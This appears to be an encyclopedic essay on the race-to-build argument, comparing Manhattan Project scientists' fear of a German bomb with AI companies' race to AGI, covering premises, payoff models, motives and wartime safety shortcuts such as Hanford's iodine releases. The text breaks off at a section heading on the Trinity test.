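# The argument that a rival would otherwise build it first, from the Manhattan Project to the makers of artificial general intelligence

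## The argument for building first, and three explanations of corner-cutting

The race-to-build rationale is the argument that one should build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise have it first. Scientists used it to justify work on the atomic bomb, and founders of AI companies use it to justify work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

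The physicist Joseph Rotblat believed that scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction, but in late 1939 he began experiments towards an atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one. Five years later he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he resigned, as he recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost definitely develop AI whatever anyone did. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

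People who reason this way have a motive to hurry, and hurrying can lead to corner-cutting, which here means dropping, shortening or postponing a safety measure, or breaking a rule or promise, to go faster. It is harder to tell whether the reasoning itself causes the corner-cutting. Some critics of the AI companies blame an ethics centred on the far future, others blame beliefs about how near the technology is and who else is pursuing it, and others blame money and ambition.

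### The premises of the rationale

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology whatever we do.
2. A particular rival is trying to build it and could get there first.
3. It would be much worse for that rival to have it first than for us to.
4. Our joining in improves the outcome by more than it harms it by speeding everyone up.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the two usual reasons for thinking the technology inevitable. One is "Gabor's Law", the maxim that people end up doing whatever is technically possible. The other is substitution, meaning that if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would continue. Substitution is the better reason, since it requires only that several companies have similar means. But it is partly circular, because each company can point to the others, and they all continue because they all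 expect one another to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the version of the argument that applies to states. A government that wants to race assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It also assumes that its own security depends on who gets that lead, and that another state is racing or probably will. This version concerns national self-interest, so it leaves out what the race does to everyone else. Its supporters answer that research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its makers intend, may advance mainly by studying more capable systems, in which case slowing the race would also slow safety work.

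Unlike AI builders, bomb builders could assume they would control what they built, because a bomb does nothing until its owner sets it off. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), objects that the case for racing to AGI depends on an unstated assumption that the state that develops it will be able to control it. If nobody can, it matters much less whether we or a rival builds it first.

If the rival turns out not to be trying, the premise that a particular competitor is close is false. The premise about net benefit also fails, because joining in no longer keeps the technology out of worse hands and only speeds up its development. The remaining premises can still be true. Somebody may still build the technology in thirty years, and a Nazi bomb would have been terrible whether or not anyone in Germany was making one. That may be partly why the rationale can still sound right after the fact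 that supported it has gone.

A committed racer might reply that being first is valuable even if nobody else is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the disagreement with a simple game between two powers, A and B, each of which can race or hold back. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| What the two powers do | Value to A, as supporters of racing see it | Value to A, after the two philosophers' objections |
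|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

In the supporters' column, A does better by racing whatever B does (4 against 3 if B holds back, and 2 against 0 if B races). The same goes for B, so both race and end with 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and A's best choice in it doesn't depend on what A believes about B. The objections change two entries. Racing together is worth less because it brings risks of war and of losing control of the AI. Racing alone is also worth less, because rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project, so a lone racer may never get a decisive advantage. A then gets the same from racing alone as from mutual restraint, so these numbers alone give A no reason to hold back. The case for restraint depends on a further claim by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,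 that a power which races makes its opponent more likely to race, which would lower A's payoff from 3 to 1.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further, arguing that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous for the country that runs it. The paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best when both hold back and races only for fear that the other will. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 to A, with the other revised values unchanged, and let *p* be the chance that B races. Racing is then worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, and holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*), so racing is better only if *p* is above one half. A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to race, and a mistaken belief is enough to start a race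 that neither side wanted.

### Building to deter and building to win

Rotblat wanted the bomb only as a deterrent. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, the only way to stop him from using it was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used", he wrote half a century later in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996). A close second place may be good enough for deterrence, which depends on the ability to strike back. A builder who only wants to deter can also stop when the rival stops.

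Building to win is a different project, and its best-known recent statement is a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely, in part for the sake of safety. With a "healthy lead", it could spend some of that lead on extra alignment work at the critical moment, and Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises doubts about several steps of this argument. China might start a preventive war before the lead was complete. An American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The plan also assumes a government that wants a safety regime, but the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A further difficulty is that the leader has to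 slow down at some point, and the fear that produced the lead remains a reason not to.

Some recent writers on AI use "deterrence" in another sense. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter anyone from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes near it. Rotblat, by contrast, wanted to deter the use of the bomb. A state can also take part in this plan without racing to build superintelligence itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but warn that it could escalate into nuclear conflict.

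A project begun to deter a rival can become an effort to win. Rotblat told the National Security Archive that the thinking in the bomb project gradually moved from needing the weapon as a deterrent to needing to use it to finish the war quickly. By then, those who had joined only to deter had helped make a bomb that others could use.

### Two beliefs and two ethical views

An imminence belief is the belief that the technology will arrive within a few years whatever one does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came close to stating one when he said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect this remark and similar ones by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a forecast is an imminence belief only if the speaker also thinks that his own restraint would not delay the technology much.

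A rivalry belief is the belief that a particular competitor is trying to build the technology and could get there first. Rotblat wrote that once the physicists in Britain had calculated that a bomb was feasible, it was natural to assume that German scientists had reached the same conclusion. A rivalry belief is separate from a belief about how soon the technology will arrive. Somebody may expect AGI in three years from a laboratory they trust, or fear a rival in a contest that will take twenty.

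Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future, with its possibly vast number of people, is a key moral priority. A stronger form makes it *the* key priority. For example, a longtermist might give money to prevent pandemics mainly because human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The person-affecting view, as used here, judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether drivers should pay more for petrol now to keep an island from sinking a century later. On a strict person-affecting view the answer is no, because hardly anyone who would live on the island then is alive today. Most people find that answer hard to accept, and Brennan uses the case to argue that concern for future people is ordinary.

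OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. According to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, it broke the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Even this is an example of corner-cutting only if OpenAI withheld the computing power to release products sooner, rather than because its managers had lost faith in the research.

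### Three explanations

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, have made the most developed case against far-future ethics. They trace the race to AGI to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym that begins with transhumanism and ends with longtermism. As Torres summarizes the thesis in *TESCREAL*, the believers expect superintelligence to engineer a paradise of "posthumans" spread across the universe. They think utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build it as quickly as possible. This reasoning can easily lead to corner-cutting, because almost any present harm looks small compared with a goal that large.

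The thesis explains why some people set out to build AGI, but not why anyone shortened a safety test. Torres's summary even includes a reason for caution, since the builders are also supposed to make sure they can control the result. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share the ideologies, but hold that these still "drive the AGI race", in a line quoted by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. This makes the claim difficult to test against the convictions of any particular engineer or manager. Gebru's own institute also points to power and self-interest. The summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes the AGI movement as centralising power while using the language of safety to evade accountability.

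Brennan replies that the philosophy matters very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay costs lives, share many assumptions about how strange and how large the future will be. They disagree about a question of fact, whether AI built with present knowledge would kill everyone. People who worry about AI generally also expect it soon. Brennan knows of no significant number who have rebuilt their lives around AI for the sake of future minds while thinking it almost impossible within two centuries.

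The second explanation is beliefs about imminence and rivalry. Rendall and colleagues argue that otherwise responsible actors may cut corners because they worry that a rival could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Fear for one's own country is enough to motivate this, even without concern for distant generations. Believing that the technology is imminent makes the fear more pressing, because it leaves no time to wait and see. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company was founded partly because of the belief that AI might have an impact like that of the industrial revolution, "perhaps in the coming decade".

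People inside the industry have put forward the third explanation. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special forms of corporate governance would not change this. TIME counted thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. They had seen the companies from within, but they were a small and self-selected group. The third explanation also covers ambition, including ambition for things other than wealth. *Rotblat Account* reports that the reason bomb scientists most often gave for staying on was curiosity about whether their calculations would come true, and that some feared for their careers.

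These explanations can all be true of the same person. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists profit, scientific progress and the fear of a less scrupulous competitor as reasons for the race. Altman's 2015 email proposed both a nonprofit whose technology would belong to the world and "startup-like compensation" for the people who built it. Quartz interpreted a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the prize is so attractive, and its strategic value so obvious, that no competitor can be trusted to slow the race.

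One motive can also produce another, which makes them even harder to weigh. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers. They think some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. A manager like this would sincerely believe in the rivalry, even though the belief came from a financial interest.

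### Evidence that would separate them

The simplest evidence on whether corner-cutting requires longtermism comes from races run by people who were not longtermists. The physicists who feared Hitler wanted to protect people then alive. If they and their employers accepted grave risks for speed, corner-cutting does not require longtermism. Longtermism could still make it worse, but even the direction of its effect is disputed, because having a larger future at stake can be a reason for care as well as for haste.

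The reverse case would be people who have such an ethics but see no rival. If they still rush, the ethics may be enough by itself to explain it. If they slow down, fear of a rival was probably the cause of the rushing. Clear examples are scarce. Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres count among the TESCREALists, comes close, since a person who expects AGI to kill everyone has no reason to care which company builds it, and he asks for a halt. But he disagrees with the builders both about the danger and about whether it matters who builds AGI first, so his case cannot show which difference matters.

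How people act after they stop believing that a rival will build the technology first is more telling, because the people and the technology stay the same while one belief changes. Someone who was building only because of the rival should stop or at least slow down, while someone who was building out of curiosity, for a career or for money has no reason to. Rotblat left and most of his colleagues stayed, which suggests that fear of a rival was not their only motive. Such cases need careful reading, though, because a new reason can replace the old one, as the war with Japan did for some of the bomb scientists. The belief may also fade slowly. Rotblat suspected soon after he reached Los Alamos that his fear was groundless, but he worked on for months in case the Germans had found a shortcut.

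In companies, it is hardest to distinguish fear of a rival from commercial motives, because the rival who might build AGI first is usually also a competitor for customers. A company's attitude to binding rules can help somewhat. A rule that slowed every competitor equally would remove the danger that a worse actor gets ahead, so a company moved only by that danger should welcome it. A company moved by revenue would have less reason to, because it would still lose early sales. The test works only if the rule covers the rival in question, so it would fail if the rule were an American law and the company feared China.

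## 1939 to 1943: the fear of a German bomb and what Germany was doing

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring, physicists in several countries had found that the splitting also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. All of this appeared in journals that anyone could read. Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate with whom several of the later American bomb physicists had studied or worked.

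### The case for building, 1939 to 1941

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had asked for his help, and the two men later gave different accounts of who had written it. Einstein wrote in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) that a chain reaction would almost certainly be possible soon, but that a bomb was "much less certain" and might be too heavy for an aeroplane. He asked for a go-between to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and money for university experiments. He mentioned Germany only at the end and did not claim that it was trying to build a bomb. He wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and guessed that this was because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior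 German official, belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

Germany did halt uranium sales, which Preston (2016), in the student paper *The Nazi Atomic Bomb*, traces to a conference that the physicist Abraham Esau called in Berlin in April 1939. Roosevelt got the letter only in mid-October, and his first response fell well short of what Szilard had hoped for.

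The full argument for production came from Britain. Frisch was by then in Birmingham, where he and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, wrote a short memorandum for the British government. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, admitted that they had no information that anyone else had had their idea. But the relevant data were all in print, so they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing the weapon. They expected this to be hard to detect, because the plant for preparing the uranium would be too small to attract attention. They argued that no shelter could protect many people, so the best reply to a German bomb was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Preparing the uranium would take several months even if all went well, so a country that waited until it knew Germany had the weapon would start too late. They wanted production to begin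 at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. They doubted that Britain could use it at all, since the radioactivity would probably kill large numbers of civilians.

This argument does not require a belief that Germany was already building a bomb. Frisch and Peierls allowed that quite possibly nobody in Germany had thought of it, and they asked for secrecy so that no rumour would set a German scientist thinking. Their conclusion still follows because it depends mostly on the consequences of being wrong. If a Nazi monopoly would be a catastrophe and there would be no time to catch up, even a modest chance of one is reason enough to begin. The weak point is their assumption that a bomb would be quick to make and its factory easy to hide. This assumption made a German bomb seem more likely, and it also meant that the absence of any sign of one was very weak evidence against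 it. The American plants later showed that the assumption was badly wrong.

Rotblat, in Liverpool, came to the same conclusion independently, but with more difficulty. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, that he had needed months to work out a justification. He had read a German article that ended by mentioning military applications, so he knew somebody there had thought of them. In August 1939 he went back to Poland and showed his rough calculations to his old teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, who could see nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein refused to advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat returned to England just before the war began. After Poland fell within weeks, he expected Britain to make peace and leave Germany supreme, and he took his plan to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory. For a long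 time he didn't know that anyone else in Britain was working on the problem.

German military power finally persuaded Rotblat, though he had learned nothing new about German uranium research. Poland's defeat made the prospect of a Nazi bomb more frightening but no more probable. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), after the war he also rejected his reasoning about deterrence, concluding that Hitler would have used the bomb despite the threat of retaliation. If he was right, the case for building a bomb purely as a deterrent would have failed even if Germany had been building one.

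In July 1941 the MAUD committee, which the British government had set up after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, reported on whether a bomb was feasible. According to the extract from its report at the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, a rare form of water that is useful in some reactors. The committee thought heavy water had little immediate military value, but suggested that the Germans might have realised this by then, and that its own line of work would probably occur to "any capable physicist". This stretched the evidence, because heavy water pointed towards a reactor and the committee supposed that the Germans had since moved on to something more dangerous.

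According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the MAUD report also reminded officials in Washington that fission was a German discovery and that much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been working on uranium since spring 1940. A New York Times report of May 1940, cited by Preston, had gone further, saying that every German scientist in the field had orders to drop all other research.

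### What Germany was doing

Germany did have a uranium project. Esau had gathered a first group of physicists in April 1939, and the Army Ordnance Office took over when the war started. The members called themselves the Uranium Club. One of them, Erich Bagge, later recalled that their task was to find out for certain whether nuclear energy was feasible. He said a negative answer would be just as useful as a positive one, since it would mean that the enemy could not have it either. So the Germans were also thinking about their rivals, but this only led them to investigate whether nuclear energy was feasible.

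*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes what came of the German research. Frisch and Peierls had suggested that British intelligence watch Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented a good method for separating isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in weight. The chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth did try his method on uranium, with his support, but found that it worked poorly and gave it up in autumn 1941. They turned to centrifuges but never got beyond experiments. Plutonium, an element that forms in reactors, offered another possible route to a bomb, and an American article had pointed to it in June 1940. When the army reviewed the project in February 1942, the introduction and conclusion of its report praised that prospect, but the technical part, which drew on about 140 secret papers, shows that nobody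 had acted on it. The plan was to get a reactor running first and then perhaps use it to drive ships. The army thought it was too early to judge the prospects for explosives.

By then the army was already withdrawing from the uranium work. After the setbacks in Russia in December 1941, the authorities ordered a stop to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and Army Ordnance decided to return the work to the Reich Research Council, which oversaw general scientific research. The physicists still had one chance to ask for a large programme when they met Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, in June 1942. Speer came away convinced that an atomic bomb was futile. Popp and colleagues, who rely on his memoirs here, say that he started the V-2 rocket programme only after that.

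The physicists had not pressed him very hard. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* draws on conversations that the British secretly recorded in 1945 among ten German scientists held at Farm Hall, a country house. After the news of Hiroshima, Heisenberg told the others that in spring 1942 the physicists had persuaded the politicians that it could be done and had received large funds for the first time. But he said they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men. The work continued as reactor research at several institutes, and even the last German reactor experiment, in early 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction.

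In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) notes that the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 were decisive for both the German and American programs. The Germans concluded that a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war and gave it low priority, while the Americans expanded their work because a bomb might decide the war if the fighting went on long enough.

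### Two billion dollars and ten million marks

Popp and colleagues use Manhattan Project records to estimate what a German bomb would have required. They find a large gap between the German effort and the Manhattan Project.

| | Manhattan Project | German uranium project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about 2 billion dollars | about 10 million marks |
| Formal start | August 1942, after some three years of research | September 1939, under the army |
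| Workforce | about 125,000 at its peak in mid-1944 | a small academic group |
| Cyclotrons (machines for nuclear research) in the country in 1939 | nine | none finished, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn |
| Uranium metal | more than 100,000 kg in a single pilot reactor | about 13,700 kg produced in the whole war |

At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the German budget was 4 million dollars, one five-hundredth of the American budget of 2 billion. Popp and colleagues also estimate that 2 billion dollars was about as large a burden on the American economy as 2 billion marks was on the German one. By that measure, the American effort was two hundred times as large. Electricity for just one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost nearly 8 million dollars. Popp and colleagues call this about equal to the whole German investment, but at their exchange rate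 it is twice as much.

Oak Ridge, which prepared uranium, cost about 1.2 billion dollars, and by the end of the war it used nearly one per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, cost 390 million dollars, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos cost 74 million. One historian estimates that some 485,000 people, about one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. Frisch and Peierls had expected that preparing enough uranium for a bomb would take several months, but it took Oak Ridge two and a half years from the start of construction.

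A uranium bomb was therefore out of Germany's reach. Plutonium was cheaper, and Popp and colleagues examine whether a plutonium bomb could have been ready in time. To change the course of the war, Germany would have needed a few bombs by the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The plutonium route became apparent only in June 1940, which left about four years. They conclude that a coordinated and aggressive project might have produced a few bombs if it had begun by about the middle of 1940, though with a very low chance of success. But Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon. It also had no equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for a decision. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed.

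Even this favourable scenario assumes terrible working conditions. About 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2, and a third of them died. Popp and colleagues treat that workforce as an upper limit for a bomb project and expect that its workers would have handled radioactive material without adequate protection. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, had also worried that the Nazis might use forced labour and ignore safety precautions to speed up production.

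### Did the German scientists try?

Walker, the leading historian of the German project, agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. But in a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, he adds that the scientists did try, if trying means working "as hard as they could" with the materials and resources available. He leaves readers to decide whether to define it that way.

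Popp and colleagues disagree sharply. They point out that nobody followed up the plutonium idea for about eighteen months, and that German journals published some 500 articles on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Heisenberg also published a book on cosmic rays during the war. He and von Weizsäcker blocked a plan to bring a captured cyclotron from Copenhagen to Germany, where physicists could have used it to study plutonium. In his review, Reed objects to Walker's statement that nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics in summer 1942 either. He cites British and American reports from 1940 and 1941 that had already covered questions the Germans never took up. Reed is a co-author of the 2026 paper, so his review is not independent support for it, but the reports he cites do exist.

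There is also evidence for Walker's view. Popp and colleagues accept that German and American reactor research ran roughly in parallel until the middle of 1942, when groups in Leipzig and Chicago got encouraging results within weeks of each other, though the Germans had far less material. Harteck and Groth kept working on centrifuges despite shortages and air raids. Probably some of these men worked hard on reactors and separation methods, and nobody worked seriously on a bomb. It is harder to establish what they wanted. At Farm Hall, von Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn replied that he did not believe it, and Bagge privately called it absurd to claim this of all of them. They were talking after Hiroshima, when each had a reputation to protect, so none of it is good evidence of what they had wanted in 1941.

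From mid-1942 at the latest, Germany could not have built a bomb first, though historians can still argue about whether it tried.

### Whether the fear was reasonable

In 1939 and 1940 the Allied scientists had good grounds for their fear, even though it was mistaken. They knew that German chemists had discovered fission, that Germany had restricted uranium sales and that a Berlin institute had turned to uranium research. They also knew that the basic reasoning took little time. Frisch and Peierls seem to have written their memorandum in a few days, and they had learned their physics from many of the same teachers as the members of the Uranium Club. The Allied scientists naturally supposed that Heisenberg could do the same, and he probably could have, but they were wrong to infer from this that the Germans had done it.

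From 1941 the evidence began to suggest that Germany had no large bomb project. Peierls searched the German journals and concluded that there was "no crash program" that needed many scientists. Anyone who knew German physics could see that its leading figures were still publishing on other subjects. Klaus Fuchs, who worked with Peierls, examined a German article on isotope separation, probably in late 1941, and thought it of little practical value. In August 1942 the two men surveyed about six months of German publications and again found little to alarm them. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) adds that by the summer of 1942 the British knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two German addresses, and did not tell the Americans. This claim comes from a popular history site, and two addresses would not have ruled out a larger effort elsewhere.

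None of this could settle the matter, since a published article might be a trick. Fuchs warned that the one he had read could be a "blind". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, read a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, and he too wondered whether the ignorance was feigned. Heisenberg claimed after the war that he had tried to tell Allied scientists, through Niels Bohr, that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Reed doubts that such a message would have helped if it had arrived, because the Allies would probably have taken it for disinformation and worked harder.

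Preston calls the Allied anxiety "wholly understandable", and that seems right about the decision to begin research. The case for spending two billion dollars is less clear, because it depended more on how likely a German bomb was. Each new American plant was further evidence of how much a bomb required, and so of how unlikely it was that Germany, under bombardment and fighting on several fronts, was secretly making a similar effort. Rotblat drew that inference when he saw Los Alamos in 1944.

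Fear of Germany was probably not the government's only reason for building the bomb. The MAUD committee had also told Washington that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, which would have been a reason to build one whether or not Germany had a project. Still, Walker finds it difficult to imagine such an investment without the German project and credible reports of it. *Always the Target*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, says that the émigré scientists joined for one overriding reason, to have the bomb before Germany did. The scientists' own accounts make fear of a German bomb a better explanation of why they joined than of why the government paid.

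The United States formally established the Manhattan Project in August 1942, the same month Fuchs and Peierls wrote their survey. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated the German journals as proof. But reading them took little effort, and the Americans probably never did it systematically.

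## 1942 to 1945: the risks the bomb project accepted for speed

The Manhattan Project's managers accepted serious risks to their workers, and to people who had never heard of the project, to get a bomb before Germany did and, later, before the war ended. They were not acting on a philosophy of the far future. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the dates of their decisions help show which risks the fear of a German bomb can explain.

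### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer met a group of physicists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, was interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If the energy released by that fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer thought the question serious enough to take in person to his superior, Arthur Compton.

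Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, did the calculation. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller soon agreed. Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This limits the argument for building the bomb first, because it treats human extinction as worse than a German victory. It also reverses the slogan "Better dead than Red". Compton had no theory about future generations, but he saw concern for humanity as a whole as a reason to stop. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that a German test could also have ignited the atmosphere. If the danger had been real, getting ahead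 of Germany would not have removed it.

The probability often attached to this story is unreliable. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The Nautilus article also points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton, that Compton had never seen his calculations, and that there was no chance of ignition. There is no good evidence that anyone during the war chose an acceptable probability of destroying the world.

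In a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would heat the air with the rate at which hot electrons would lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is so transparent. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They still found that the losses always exceed the gains, so a self-propagating reaction was unlikely at any temperature, according to the summary in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but reaching dangerous temperatures would have required bombs far larger than any then under consideration. They recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental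 support.

Bethe had made a simpler argument earlier that year in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that protons would need several million years to use up the carbon even inside the sun, where conditions favour fusion more than they do around a bomb. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out ignition of the atmosphere or the oceans under any circumstances.

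The wartime physicists were right, but Ord doubts that they had checked well enough. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people who did the calculations wanted the bomb to be possible. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. That team had more time and knew more about fusion than the wartime physicists. Ord suggests that a second group could have done the wartime calculation independently, or a "red team" could have argued against continuing. Either could have worked in secret. Nobody seems to have shortened the check to save time, so its main weakness came from secrecy rather than the race.

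### Hanford and the reckless rival

Hanford is a clearer case of risk accepted for speed. Groves and his contractor, DuPont, had to design industrial-scale plutonium reactors when the only working reactor was a small experiment in Chicago. They ordered a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge but did not wait for its results. When the pilot first ran in November 1943, about 5,300 people were already living in the construction camp at Hanford, as Popp and colleagues record. The pilot could not have tested the whole Hanford design anyway, because it was cooled by air and the Hanford reactors by water.

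The first Hanford reactor started in late September 1944 but soon shut down because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, which stopped the chain reaction. DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 2,000 fuel channels, although the physicists thought 1,500 would be enough and some resented the delay. This precaution saved the schedule, because fuel in the extra channels allowed the reactor to overcome the xenon.

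The plant's neighbours had less protection. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and can damage it or cause cancer. Half of it decays every eight days, so the simplest safeguard is to wait. According to interviews in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Exploring the Reactor*, Hanford's fuel usually sat in water for about 90 days before workers dissolved it to extract the plutonium. According to the National Academies, this wait was only a few days in the first few years because plutonium was needed urgently. About two-thirds of the iodine remains after five days, compared with less than a two-thousandth after 90 days.

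Waiting would have postponed the first bomb by up to three months but would not have lowered Hanford's steady output, which Popp and colleagues put at enough plutonium for a bomb about every eleven days. The operators also often ran the reactors above their rated power to speed production.

*More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, from the United States public health agency ATSDR, reports that Hanford released an estimated 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it between 1944 and 1951, with the peak in 1945. Children under about five in three nearby counties received the highest doses. Haste was one cause, but CDC's *HTDS Guide* attributes the radioactive releases mainly to rising production and a lack of filters, and the technology for controlling them was new. The managers did pay some attention to contamination. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's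 *Colonel Franklin Matthias’s Interview (1965)*, Hanford's commanding officer described testing salmon for radioactivity from the reactors' cooling water, which went back into the Columbia River. But secrecy kept the neighbours from protecting themselves, and the government did not publish the main records of the releases until 1986.

Groves worried that Germany might use forced labour and skip safety precautions. He knew roughly how long a plutonium plant took with American precautions, and a rival who skipped them would need less time. Every safeguard the Americans kept, such as cooling fuel for 90 days, would then make Germany seem further ahead. The assumption is also hard to disprove from a distance, because failing to find a large, careful German plant does not rule out a smaller, more dangerous one. Popp and colleagues report the worry but do not connect it with any particular American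 shortcut, so it is evidence of pressure on safety rather than of a decision to reduce it.

A similar fear led to dangerous research. The Americans ran their first reactor in late 1942 and feared that Germany had been running one for years. Ord recounts that by mid-1943 some leading scientists thought the Germans might have stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food. These scientists began theoretical work on a similar weapon, looking for materials that were easy to make and that the body would readily absorb. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to use this method.

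Fear of a German bomb can explain why Groves built Hanford so quickly, but it explains much less of the iodine released there. Workers began extracting plutonium at Hanford only in December 1944, around the time Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and most of the releases came after that. By then the managers were hurrying to finish the bomb before the war with Japan ended, a reason that no longer applied after 1945.

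### Fallout from the Trinity test

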